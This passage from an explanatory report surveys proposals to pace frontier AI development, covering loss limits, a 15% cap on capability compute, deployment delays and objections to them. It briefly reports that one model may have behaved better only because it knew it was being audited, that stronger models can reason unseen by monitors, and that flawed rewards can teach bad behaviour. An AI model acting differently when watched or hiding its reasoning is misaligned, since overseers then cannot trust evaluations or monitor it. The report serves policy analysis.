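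Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training the model partly on a different objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss, but to score badly on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

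Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the reward of just one can teach bad behaviour. In automated audits of four models with similar post-training, misbehaviour scores fell as the base model grew:

| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misbehaviour score (lower is better) |
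|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit. Stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

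### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the inputs to AI research rather than its outputs. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Work that makes models more capable could then use no more than 15% of a company's computing power. The rest could go to serving customers and safety research.

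They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap spends 66% of its computing on capability work, so a 15% cap would cut that work's computing 4.4-fold. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on research compute to the power 0.45, software progress would be about half as fast (4.4^0.45 = 1.9). A year of progress would then take about two years, which matches their estimate. The slowdown could be greater, because AI agents working on capabilities would also have to run within the 15%.

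*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also predicts a strong effect. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

The hardest part may be deciding what counts as capability work. A method for making models follow instructions can improve both safety and usefulness. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, since companies would otherwise relabel projects to escape the cap. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but would leave no exempt computing for safety. On their website for the plan, Larsen and Dean estimate the error with strong auditing at about 6%, and warn that executives could still deceive the auditors or move work to outside chips.

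AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a different rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for its new frontier models, with an exemption for safety work.

### Objections to pacing

The most common objection to slowing down is competition with China. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer from anyone. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, but Qian argues that fear of losing makes any lead feel too small.

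President Trump rejected the September proposal, and President Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. A later White House accord recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

Voluntary delays are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

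Other critics think the proposals are too weak. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that its safety standards are woefully inadequate. Larsen and Dean say the year gained by their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and should be used to set up stronger controls. Some supporters want only a mild slowdown. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

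Delay also harms people. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes about a father who died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it.

Progress might also rebound when a cap ends, because researchers would keep having ideas while it lasted and companies would keep buying chips for their customers. If gw is right that OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 came from using two years of stored-up ideas and spare computing power at once, a company leaving a cap could make a similar jump.
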